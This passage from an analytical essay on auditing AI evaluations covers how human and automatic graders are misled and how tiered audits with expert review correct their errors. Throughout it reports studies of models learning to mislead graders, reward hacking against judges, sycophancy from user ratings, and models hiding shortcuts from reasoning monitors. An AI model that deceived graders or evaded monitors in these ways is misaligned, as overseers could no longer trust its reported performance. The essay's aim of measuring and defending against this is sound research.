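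Wang mainly asked what determines the depth of the exploitation, meaning the share of initially rejected kinds of wrong answer that the judge comes to accept. The two candidates were the judge's quality and the capability gap, which compares the judge's skill with the model's. Across the twelve pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality (interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (interval including zero). This favours judge quality, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero, so the twelve pairings cannot formally separate the two explanations. Judge size is not a reliable sign of quality. Larger judges were exploited less than smaller ones from the same family, but with the smaller model, depth was 37% for the 7B Qwen judge and 85% for the 7B OLMo judge.

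The speed of exploitation was also evidence against the capability gap as an explanation. The gap was larger between the smaller model and the 3B Qwen judge than between the larger model and the 7B judge, so it should have protected the 3B judge for at least as long. But training reached the halfway point of exploitation 3.5 times sooner against the 3B judge.

The experiment included no human auditors, so it cannot show how they would have fared. Its judges were models that gave one-word verdicts without any working. The 7B Qwen judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, an error that a person working on paper would probably have caught. But people also get tired and hurried in ways that these judges do not. Nobody has measured where a human auditor would fall in the table, and the trend may not extend to graders of a different kind. The experiment also covered only one easy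 subject and small models, and the one judge smaller than the model it graded was about equally good at the problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about graders who are clearly less able than the system they grade, which is the case that matters most for advanced AI.

### Deception without training on the grader

A system can also mislead a grader that played no part in its training or selection. It may have been instructed to deceive, or it may have learned goals that it can achieve better by winning approval than by being honest, and its general knowledge of how people check work may be enough for it to succeed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training and behaviour that researchers induce, for example by telling a model to deceive its readers. Induced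 deception shows that a model can mislead, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) models evaluated systems as strategic players that may distort what they report. When Robertson and Koyejo deliberately manipulated outputs, the scores of language-model judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Because the researchers chose the manipulations, this result is evidence that the judges are weak, but it is not evidence of what systems will do.

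Deliberate deception is harder to anticipate than the effects of training. An evaluator who tracks f across checkpoints may see it rise steadily during training, but a deceptive system's f could jump after a change in its instructions. Drawing a random audit sample after the system has produced its outputs gives some protection, because the system cannot be honest only on the outputs that will be audited, though it can still mislead the auditors on every output.

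### Why a fresh audit may miss the problem

A developer who trains against an automatic judge can commission a new audit after each round, but this may not be enough.

1. A fresh audit corrects the automatic judge's new errors.
2. It does so only where the auditors disagree with the judge.
3. A wrong output that both approve adds nothing to the rectifier.
4. Judges trained on human verdicts tend to inherit human errors.
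5. So optimisation against the judge can increase the share of wrong outputs that both approve, which further audits cannot detect.

The first three statements follow from the PPI formula. Of every 100 outputs in the running example, 40 are wrong. Suppose the judge and the auditors both approve 11 of these, the judge alone approves 12, the auditors alone approve 1, and both reject 16. Suppose training then leads the judge to approve 12 of the 16 that both had rejected, although all 12 are still wrong. The new estimate depends on whether the auditors still reject these newly approved outputs.

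| | True accuracy | Judge passes | Auditors pass | Rectifier | PPI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 69% | −11 | 69% |
| New errors mislead only the judge | 60% | 92% | 69% | −23 | 69% |
| New errors mislead judge and auditors | 60% | 92% | 81% | −11 | 81% |

If the new errors mislead only the judge, the fresh audit removes all of them from the estimate. If they also mislead the auditors, the rectifier is the same as before training, and the developer would conclude that the judge was as reliable as before and that the system had improved by 12 points.

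The auditors' verdicts may be used only to measure the finished system, in which case training does not reward misleading the auditors. Training directly on human verdicts at the scale of Wang's experiment is also unlikely, since each run needed 9,600 graded answers in its first 150 steps. Wen and colleagues note that a system in training receives the automatic reward but not the human verdict, so it can exploit people only if the behavior that raises the reward also misleads them.

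This objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. If the developer keeps whichever version has the better audited score, the auditors' errors affect the choice, just as they did with the ten checkpoints. And if the judge learned from human verdicts, it may have learned human errors too, which training can then exploit.

Some developers may also use a stronger grader during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using programming problems where a model could cheat by supplying its own test function. The model initially cheated in about a quarter of its answers. They ran the real tests on at most about a third of the answers that passed the weaker check, and penalized any cheating they found. When they checked the problems with the fewest passing answers first, cheating almost disappeared within about ten training steps. When they chose problems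 at random, the cheating rate was 36% to 52%. The order matters because this kind of training rewards a passing answer most when few other answers to the same problem passed.

A well-placed check can suppress the errors it detects. However, Li and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable, and they warn that one that misses some errors would push the model towards those errors. Human auditors used as the stronger check would remove only the mistakes they notice. Such an audit also could not serve as the sample for prediction-powered inference, because some outputs would have no chance of being selected.

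Many known exploits that fool automatic judges look absurd to a human reader. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as the solution to a mathematics problem. One judge accepted each of these on more than 60% of problems. Any auditor would reject them, and the rectifier would record the difference between the judge's label and the auditor's. Automatic judges also share mistakes that people do not make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels.

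Lyu and colleagues' main result suggests that absurd exploits may not be typical. They predicted which exploit a model would find first by multiplying how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone was right in 6. Absurd answers were initially so rare (19 in 174,760 responses) that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps unless the researchers added such answers to the model's fine-tuning data. If the same rule holds for ordinary mistakes, a model that often makes plausible errors should exploit those first.

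Wang's results fit this. Nearly all of the 220 wrongly approved answers he examined were fluent solutions with a wrong plan, an arithmetic slip or a misread number. Zhou tested whether such answers also mislead graders that had no part in the training. After a Qwen model trained on its own judgments, a Llama judge's false approval rate on the model's answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Wang found weaker transfer to a Llama judge, and almost none for answers that the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge had wrongly approved. Answers that mislead one grader can therefore mislead another, but the extent depends on the graders, and neither study tested human graders.

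A grader's procedure may matter as much as who the grader is. In Zhou's experiment, a judge that saw the proposed answer first approved 72% of wrong answers, even when instructed to redo the calculation. The same judge approved only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the proposed one. This procedure might also help human auditors, but only on problems they can solve themselves.

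*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect automatic judges to learn human errors. It studies reward models, which are judges trained on human choices between pairs of answers. If the people making those choices tend to favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, an ideal reward model will learn to score agreement above correction. Using that model for training or best-of-N selection then makes agreement more common. In tests on public reward models, agreement with the user's mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The tests did not measure the people whose choices trained the reward models, so they do not show where the preference came from.

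In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared judges with people, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or flattery. The judges contradicted the human majority in 39% of cases, most often by preferring vague or jargon-filled answers that people disliked. A human audit would catch such errors. But it would miss much of the bias toward flattery, because the reward models in the study preferred flattering answers about as often as people did. Judges seem to inherit some human biases, but not all, and may exaggerate the ones they inherit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in human data.

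Human errors may also have too little pattern for a judge to learn. If an auditor approves 30% of wrong outputs purely at random, a judge cannot learn which ones will be approved. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the strongest predictor of people's ratings, yet a model built from length and other measurable features predicted their later choices only 54.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, this test was hard because people were choosing between two answers from the same system, and a language model can detect patterns that a model built from a handful of features cannot. Chew and colleagues also found that labelling errors cluster on particular items, which suggests that some human errors are systematic.

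If judges inherit some human errors, fixing only the visible ones could make the rest more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias in a reward model redirects training towards others, and that a correction for length is most likely to shift it towards flattery and confident wording. An auditor who doesn't know the answer will find unjustified confidence harder to spot than padding.

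### Evidence that would decide the question

We still lack a measurement of how often human auditors approve wrong answers before and after a system is trained to win a judge's approval. To measure this, researchers would need questions whose answers they know but auditors cannot easily check. They would train one copy of the system to win the judge's approval and another, with the same recipe, to give correct answers. Auditors would then grade outputs from both copies and the original system without knowing which system produced each output. Existing experiments with human graders cover part of this design, and their results are disputed.

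The comparison should use questions that all versions get wrong. Otherwise, f might change only because the remaining mistakes were on harder questions. The comparison would also need about 350 graded wrong outputs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 30% to 40%.

If the judge's false approval rate rises and the auditors' does not, fresh audits are enough for that kind of task. If both rise, but only in the copy trained for the judge's approval, optimisation against the judge has produced errors that re-auditing cannot detect. To find out whether the judge inherited those errors from the auditors, researchers could repeat the training with two judges, one trained on the auditors' verdicts and one on the correct answers. If it did, the auditors' false approval rate should rise more with the first judge.

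## Evidence that optimised outputs mislead human graders

The closest thing to that measurement is an experiment that Wen and colleagues ran in 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant by training it to score well with a reward model built from human ratings. They asked people to grade a system's outputs from before and after this training, on tasks where the researchers already knew the right answers.

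### The experiment

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Three to five readers without a time limit had determined which answer was correct. The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

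The team used three training rewards. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and another learned from 38,716 human preferences on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the team studied how people check code. People wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two humans and 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

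For the reading task, the graders were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they were 10 computing and electronics students. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Graders had 3 minutes per question with the passage in front of them, or 10 minutes per program with the option of running it on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one. Graders did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

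| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The false approval rates come only from questions that both versions got wrong. The sampling plan allowed for about 100 such questions per case, which gives each rise a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Between 71% and 90% of graders made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the effect was not limited to a few people. The programming result has the weakest statistical support, with ten graders and a p-value of 0.049.

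If accuracy stays the same, the share of all outputs that graders wrongly approve rises by half the sum of the increases in approval and in wrong verdicts. For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.4 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the imitated verdicts, the wrongly approved share rose by 10.8 points, more than the whole rise in approval, because graders also approved fewer of the correct answers.

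An audit would have recorded all this as progress. With 400 audit labels for each version and no automatic judge, a gain of 14.3 points would be statistically significant at least 98% of the time. The false approval rates for programs are almost the same as the 30% and 48% assumed earlier for two versions of a system that were equally accurate but not equally convincing.

As a control, the team trained the models on actual correctness and had people grade the outputs for 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and false approval rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is less clean for the reading task, because the control reward depended only on the chosen answer and did not reward better arguments. Graders often responded that they were unsure, which counted as not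 approving.

### How wrong outputs got past the graders

A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so graders with 3 minutes could only check parts of it. This helped the trained model mislead them. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the grader cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained version also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version argued more consistently. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which graders would find in the text if they checked.

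Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a grader wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. A program that passed all of a grader's tests could still be far from correct. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the grader's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its structure was clear and people easily found the error.

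The trained model's code was generally harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so graders had to rely more on testing. It also contained fewer of the errors they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more grading mistakes.

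The reward accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests, and the graders ran a few easy tests of their own. If a wrong program passes both sets of tests, the reward and the graders make the same error, and a fresh audit cannot remove it.

Wen and colleagues also tried to find the wrong outputs without graders, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had tested a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe ranked flawed programs as more suspect than sound ones 99.3% of the time. On the RLHF-trained model, even an improved version did little better than chance, so success at detecting planted deception is poor evidence that a probe can replace the human check. One possible reason for the difference in performance is that a sleeper agent switches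 into a distinct mode when it writes bad code, while a model that has learned to produce plausible answers may have no such mode to detect.

### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute that the original experiment shows how much ordinary training leads models to do so. When they reran the original code to build on it, they found that the model had almost no opportunity to learn to answer correctly in the reading task.

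During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although the model could take in 4,096. When the critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones, though it could still favour arguments that sounded right.

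The trained models' answers fit this explanation. In the critics' reruns, a trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the original team had not noticed.

The critics then fixed the set-up for one of the three cases, the reading task with the Arena reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. At least in this case, a model that could learn to answer correctly apparently did so, and its reward rose along with its accuracy.

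In a further run, the critics kept the new model and the reasoning step but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had prevented learning. But the run did not show reward hacking, which the critics define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. This contradicts their summary, where they blame the original reward hacking entirely on the missing information. The change of model or the reasoning step must have mattered too. The critics reply that this is just another sign that the original result is fragile.

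The critics' definition is also narrower than the concern about audits. Wen and colleagues were looking for approval that rises without a matching rise in accuracy, which would include a model whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance. Testing for this would require human graders, and the critics did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the other two cases, because each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days and their academic budget was tight.

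The criticism is weaker for programming. The training code cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged the dense code that graders found hard to read, so the programming result may be exaggerated. But most descriptions were complete, and a program cannot pass even two easy tests without solving part of the problem, so the reward did carry some information about correctness.

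The original team stands by its conclusions. Its first author told the critics that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in an earlier study of AI debate had not seen it in full either. The team also argues that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits. It says that withholding the story imitates real supervision, because people cannot check a long document for every answer. It adds that there is no sharp line between intended and unintended deception.

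This reply is partly convincing, because a reward learned from hurried people will miss much of what they miss. But even a hurried person with the passage on screen can look up a quotation, and Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the debate study had several other sources of information. This reward model had nothing to check an argument against. Imitating weak supervision also does not require hiding the story from the answering model. The paper described its methods as "standard, innocuous practices" and did not discuss either restriction. One of its appendix tables omits the story from both models' listed inputs, so readers could not have worked out what was missing.

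### What the human results still show

The dispute is about how the misleading outputs were produced. It does not affect the graders' verdicts, because the graders had the full passage and could run the programs. With the same instructions, time and pay, they approved far more of the wrong outputs from one version of a model than from the other. An auditor's false approval rate can therefore rise by 18 to 24 percentage points without any change in the auditor, even if producing the outputs required a faulty training process. A system that misleads people deliberately could exploit the same weaknesses.

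These rates are specific to the conditions tested. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and later models may write more convincing mistakes. But the graders were non-specialists working quickly, and people with more time or expertise might do better. Even for the untrained model's outputs, a 3-minute reading check established little. Graders approved 41% to 47% of its wrong answers, close to the half they would have approved by tossing a coin.

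It is much less certain that ordinary training produces such outputs. The repaired run suggests that gains in accuracy can outweigh a rise in false approval. Suppose the Arena-trained model's accuracy had risen from 49% to 72% while graders' false approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Wrong answers that graders approve would then have fallen from 23.8% of all outputs to 19.7%. That share would have grown only if false approval had exceeded 85%. The remaining mistakes would still be much harder to catch, which matters when a single mistake can do great harm.

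Recent models also rarely cheat in ways that automated tests can detect. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of how often AI agents exploit loopholes instead of doing a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Several models from other developers had rates above 10%. These figures are some evidence of the effects of current training, but they don't measure persuasion. A model can attempt every task honestly and still make mistakes that people find convincing, which the benchmark can't measure because it has no human graders.

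### ChatGPT and user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

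Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the ratings in the A/B test were positive. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

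The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in training, they will probably do the same in the test. OpenAI used the ratings to decide whether the model had improved, but they recorded what users liked at the time.

Flattery may also be hard to recognise in a single answer. Praise for one person's business plan might be deserved, and only someone who sees the model praise every plan can tell that the praise means nothing. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. PPI has the same weakness when each audit label covers one output. Auditors who compare several answers from the same system may notice a pattern even if they would not mark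 any single answer as an error.

The episode is suggestive but limited evidence about human auditors. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The accounts do not report how often users approved false or harmful answers, so they provide no estimate of f. Users also noticed the flattery quickly, even though the ratings had not revealed it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they consider it importantly different from training on paid annotators' verdicts. Users may enjoy being flattered, whereas annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions and so have less reason to reward flattery.

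### When the evidence itself gets worse

Auditors can also become less accurate when training removes the clues they rely on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search it for signs that the model took a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Training that acts directly on the written reasoning can teach a model to leave those signs out.

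Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

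Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with those features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 were openly discussed and 11 were not. At the end there would be 126, with 80 openly discussed and 46 not. An auditor who counted only the openly discussed ones would report a fall of about 10%, although the total had risen by 26%. An automatic monitor that counted suspicious words would be even more misleading.

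If an auditor rejects a shortcut only when the reasoning mentions it, the false approval rate f rises from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, although the auditor is just as careful as before. Real auditors can also inspect the solution, so their error rate might rise by less. Google's analysis did not measure human verdicts, and it covers a single small run. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

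Training here made the model less open about a behaviour without making the behaviour rarer, whereas in the GPT-4o case it increased a behaviour that people rewarded. A developer could cause the same problem by using audit findings to penalise suspicious reasoning. The next audit would find fewer admissions, and the developer could mistake this for better behaviour.

Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This protects the evidence from that training pressure, but not from other pressures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises Google's tests as showing that the model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. An auditor therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on the model's own account of its work. Google could count the unmentioned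 shortcuts only because the solutions also contained signs of them.

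## Audits in tiers of increasing expertise

Wen and colleagues' graders were non-specialists working under time pressure, so experts with more time might be harder to mislead. But experts are too slow and costly to grade hundreds of outputs from every version of a system. In a tiered audit, the automatic judge grades every output, ordinary auditors grade a random sample, and experts with more time and better tools grade a smaller random sample. Each level is a label tier, and its verdicts are used to correct those of the tier below.

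### A chain of corrections

As before, J is the judge's pass rate over all outputs, and j and h are the judge's and the auditors' pass rates on the audited sample. Let the experts grade k outputs that the auditors have also graded. Write e for the experts' pass rate on those k outputs and h′ for the auditors' pass rate on the same ones. The estimate is

J + (h − j) + (e − h′)

The first bracket is the usual rectifier, and the second is a rectifier for the auditors' labels. On average J and j cancel, as in ordinary PPI, and so do h and h′. This leaves the average of e, the share of outputs that the experts would approve. Mistakes by the judge or the auditors therefore cannot bias the result.

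Suppose experts re-read 100 of the 400 audited outputs in the running example. They change 12 labels from approve to reject and 3 from reject to approve, so their correction is −9 percentage points. The estimate becomes 80 − 11 − 9 = 60%, which is the system's true accuracy.

It is the true accuracy only because the experts in this example are always right. If they approved 10% of the wrong outputs and rejected 2% of the correct ones, the estimate would average 62.8%. The earlier formula for the gap between approval and truth still applies, with the experts' error rates in place of the auditors'. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls a weighted version of this chain a cascade, and it works with any grader at the top. In one of the paper's experiments, on the accuracy of biographies, the top label was the majority of five verdicts from Google's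 Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the intervals were valid for accuracy as judged by that majority.

The expert correction also needs a fresh sample for each system. The version that is more convincing but no more accurate has an approval rate of 76.2%. Reusing the first version's correction of −9 points would give an estimate of 67.2%. Experts who read the more convincing version's outputs would overturn many more approvals, and their correction of −16.2 points would bring the estimate back to 60%.

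### How precise the chain is

The experts overturn 15% of verdicts, with an average change of −9 points, so the variance of a single correction is 0.15 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142. The expert correction alone has a margin of 7.4 points with 100 expert labels and 3.7 points with 400. The rest of the chain adds some uncertainty. The table compares the margin of the complete estimate with that of the expert labels alone, using the earlier breakdown of which wrong outputs the judge and the auditors approve.

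| Method | 100 expert labels | 400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±9.6 points | ±4.8 points |
| Chain, experts read a separate sample | ±8.4 points | ±5.4 points |
| Chain, experts re-read audited outputs | ±7.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| Same chain with tuned weights | ±7.4 points | ±4.3 points |

It is better for experts to re-read audited outputs than to read a separate sample, because the two corrections then partly offset each other. If an auditor wrongly rejects an output that the judge passed, the first bracket falls and the second rises. With 400 expert labels on the same 400 outputs, h and h′ are identical and cancel, so the developer has paid for 400 auditor labels that don't affect the estimate.

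The tuned weights work as in PPI++, with one weight for each lower tier. With them, 100 expert labels give an estimate as precise as about 170 expert labels would give alone. Even unlimited auditor labels would raise that equivalent to just under 200, because the squared correlation between auditors' and experts' verdicts is only 0.47.

Adding the experts nearly doubles the audit's margin of error, from 4.0 points to 7.9, but centers the estimate on the correct value. The typical error, counting both bias and sampling error, falls from about 9.2 points without experts to about 4.0 with 100 expert labels. When two versions of a system are compared using 100 expert labels each, the difference between them has a margin of error of more than 10 points, too wide to establish most of the differences that developers see between successive versions.

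### Dividing the budget

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) gives a rule for dividing a budget between human labels and automatic grades. The number of each kind should be proportional to the standard deviation of the quantity it averages out, divided by the square root of its unit cost. The same rule applies to the weighted chain. In the example, the expert labels average out the part of the experts' verdicts that the lower tiers cannot predict, which has a standard deviation of 0.35. The auditor labels average out the part that auditors can predict but the judge cannot, which has a standard deviation of 0.25.

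Suppose an auditor label costs $5, an expert label costs $100 and automatic grades are practically free. The developer should then buy (0.25/0.35) × √20 ≈ 3.2 auditor labels for each expert label. A budget of $12,000 pays for about 103 expert labels and 330 auditor labels, and gives a margin of 7.4 points. Spending it all on 120 expert labels, while still using the judge's grades, gives 7.8 points. The auditor tier narrows the margin by less than half a point, and would stop being worthwhile if an auditor label cost more than about a tenth as much as an expert label.

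A more expensive grader is not always more useful. Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated how often users on Chatbot Arena preferred one model to another, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Using Pro alone was not the best choice at any budget, because its verdicts correlated with the human votes no better than Flash's did. Their method chooses how many outputs to send to each grader or combination of graders, and it beat every fixed arrangement they tried. It relied on Flash when the budget was small and used both judges when it was large.

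These calculations need standard deviations that evaluators do not know in advance and often estimate from a small pilot. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether such a pilot is worthwhile for audits with a single human tier. A cautious version of pilot-based allocation reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but its ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 88% to 94% of the time. The allocation also helped in only one of eight set-ups where people compared pairs of answers.

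Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method, in which the evaluator sorts the outputs into groups by automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size and averages the human labels. With ten groups, adding the best fixed correction they tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. In the tiered audit, the evaluator can similarly draw the experts' 100 outputs from the four combinations of judge and auditor verdicts, in proportion to how often each occurs. The margin is then about 7.4 points, the same as with tuned weights, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate any weights.

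### Checking only the disagreements

Sending experts only the outputs on which the judge and the auditors disagree would ruin the audit in the running example. It would reduce the experts' work, because at least one of the two must be wrong on each of these outputs, whereas a random sample contains many outputs that everyone gets right.

| Verdicts | Share of all outputs | Experts would approve | Auditor errors |
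|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and auditors approve | 66% | 55% | 11% |
| Only the judge approves | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Only the auditors approve | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Judge and auditors reject | 17% | 1% | 1% |

All figures are percentages of all outputs. The judge and the auditors disagree on 17%. Experts who reviewed only those outputs would find that the auditors had wrongly rejected 2% and wrongly approved 1%. Correcting these errors would raise the estimate from 69% to 70%, further from the true 60%. The experts would miss four-fifths of the auditors' errors, including the 11% of outputs that are wrong but approved by both the judge and the auditors. This shared error grows when a system learns to mislead both.

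Researchers who evaluate medical tests have known this problem for decades as discrepant resolution. They would compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle the cases where the two disagreed. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against this and gives an example. Two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients and disagree on 9. After a perfect third test settles the 9, the new test appears to be wrong about only one patient, and the apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test is actually wrong about 8 patients, but the old test is also wrong about 7 of them, so nobody rechecks those 7.

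The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but never back. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect third test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of methods for imperfect reference tests, also reports that this practice is generally not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

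The accepted remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed how to analyse such a sample. The evaluator multiplies each of the four cells' share of cases by the rate that the best test finds there, then adds the products. For the table above, this gives 55 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 60%. In the paper's invented example of 3,000 specimens, 200 perfect tests in each cell gave about the same precision as 1,450 perfect tests on specimens chosen regardless of their first two results.

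By the same reasoning, the estimate is most precise when expert reviews are divided among the cells in proportion to each cell's size times the standard deviation of its expert verdicts. In the running example, about 70 of every 100 expert reviews should go to outputs that both the judge and the auditors approved, and about 18 to outputs on which they disagreed. The jointly approved outputs get the most reviews because they form by far the largest cell and a sixth of those approvals are wrong.

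The same rule applies when an AI system reports its own uncertainty. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) send experts the items about which a model is least certain and keep the model's labels for the rest. To choose the uncertainty cutoff, they first have experts label a random sample of all the items, which gives an upper limit on the error among the labels they keep. Without that sample, experts would never check items that the model labeled confidently but incorrectly. The guarantee also assumes that the expert labels are correct.

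### Recent audits of benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a group of physicists and computer scientists, audited six sets of physics questions. To save expert time, they checked four of the sets only on questions where every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. It had 98 such questions, of which 86 had a faulty question or reference answer, 4 had a grading error and 8 had been answered wrongly by the model.

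This is strong evidence about the rejected answers but no evidence about the accepted ones, where the model may have matched a wrong reference answer. The team dropped the 86 faulty questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. If the model had scored zero on those 86, dropping them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions.

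Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, illustrates what the shortcut can miss. The experts checked every question and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one accepted answer on 72% of the questions, so an audit restricted to the 14 with no accepted answer would have missed at least 16 of the faulty questions. Many of the faults were missing assumptions, which do not always make the reference answer wrong, but an evaluator needs to know about them either way.

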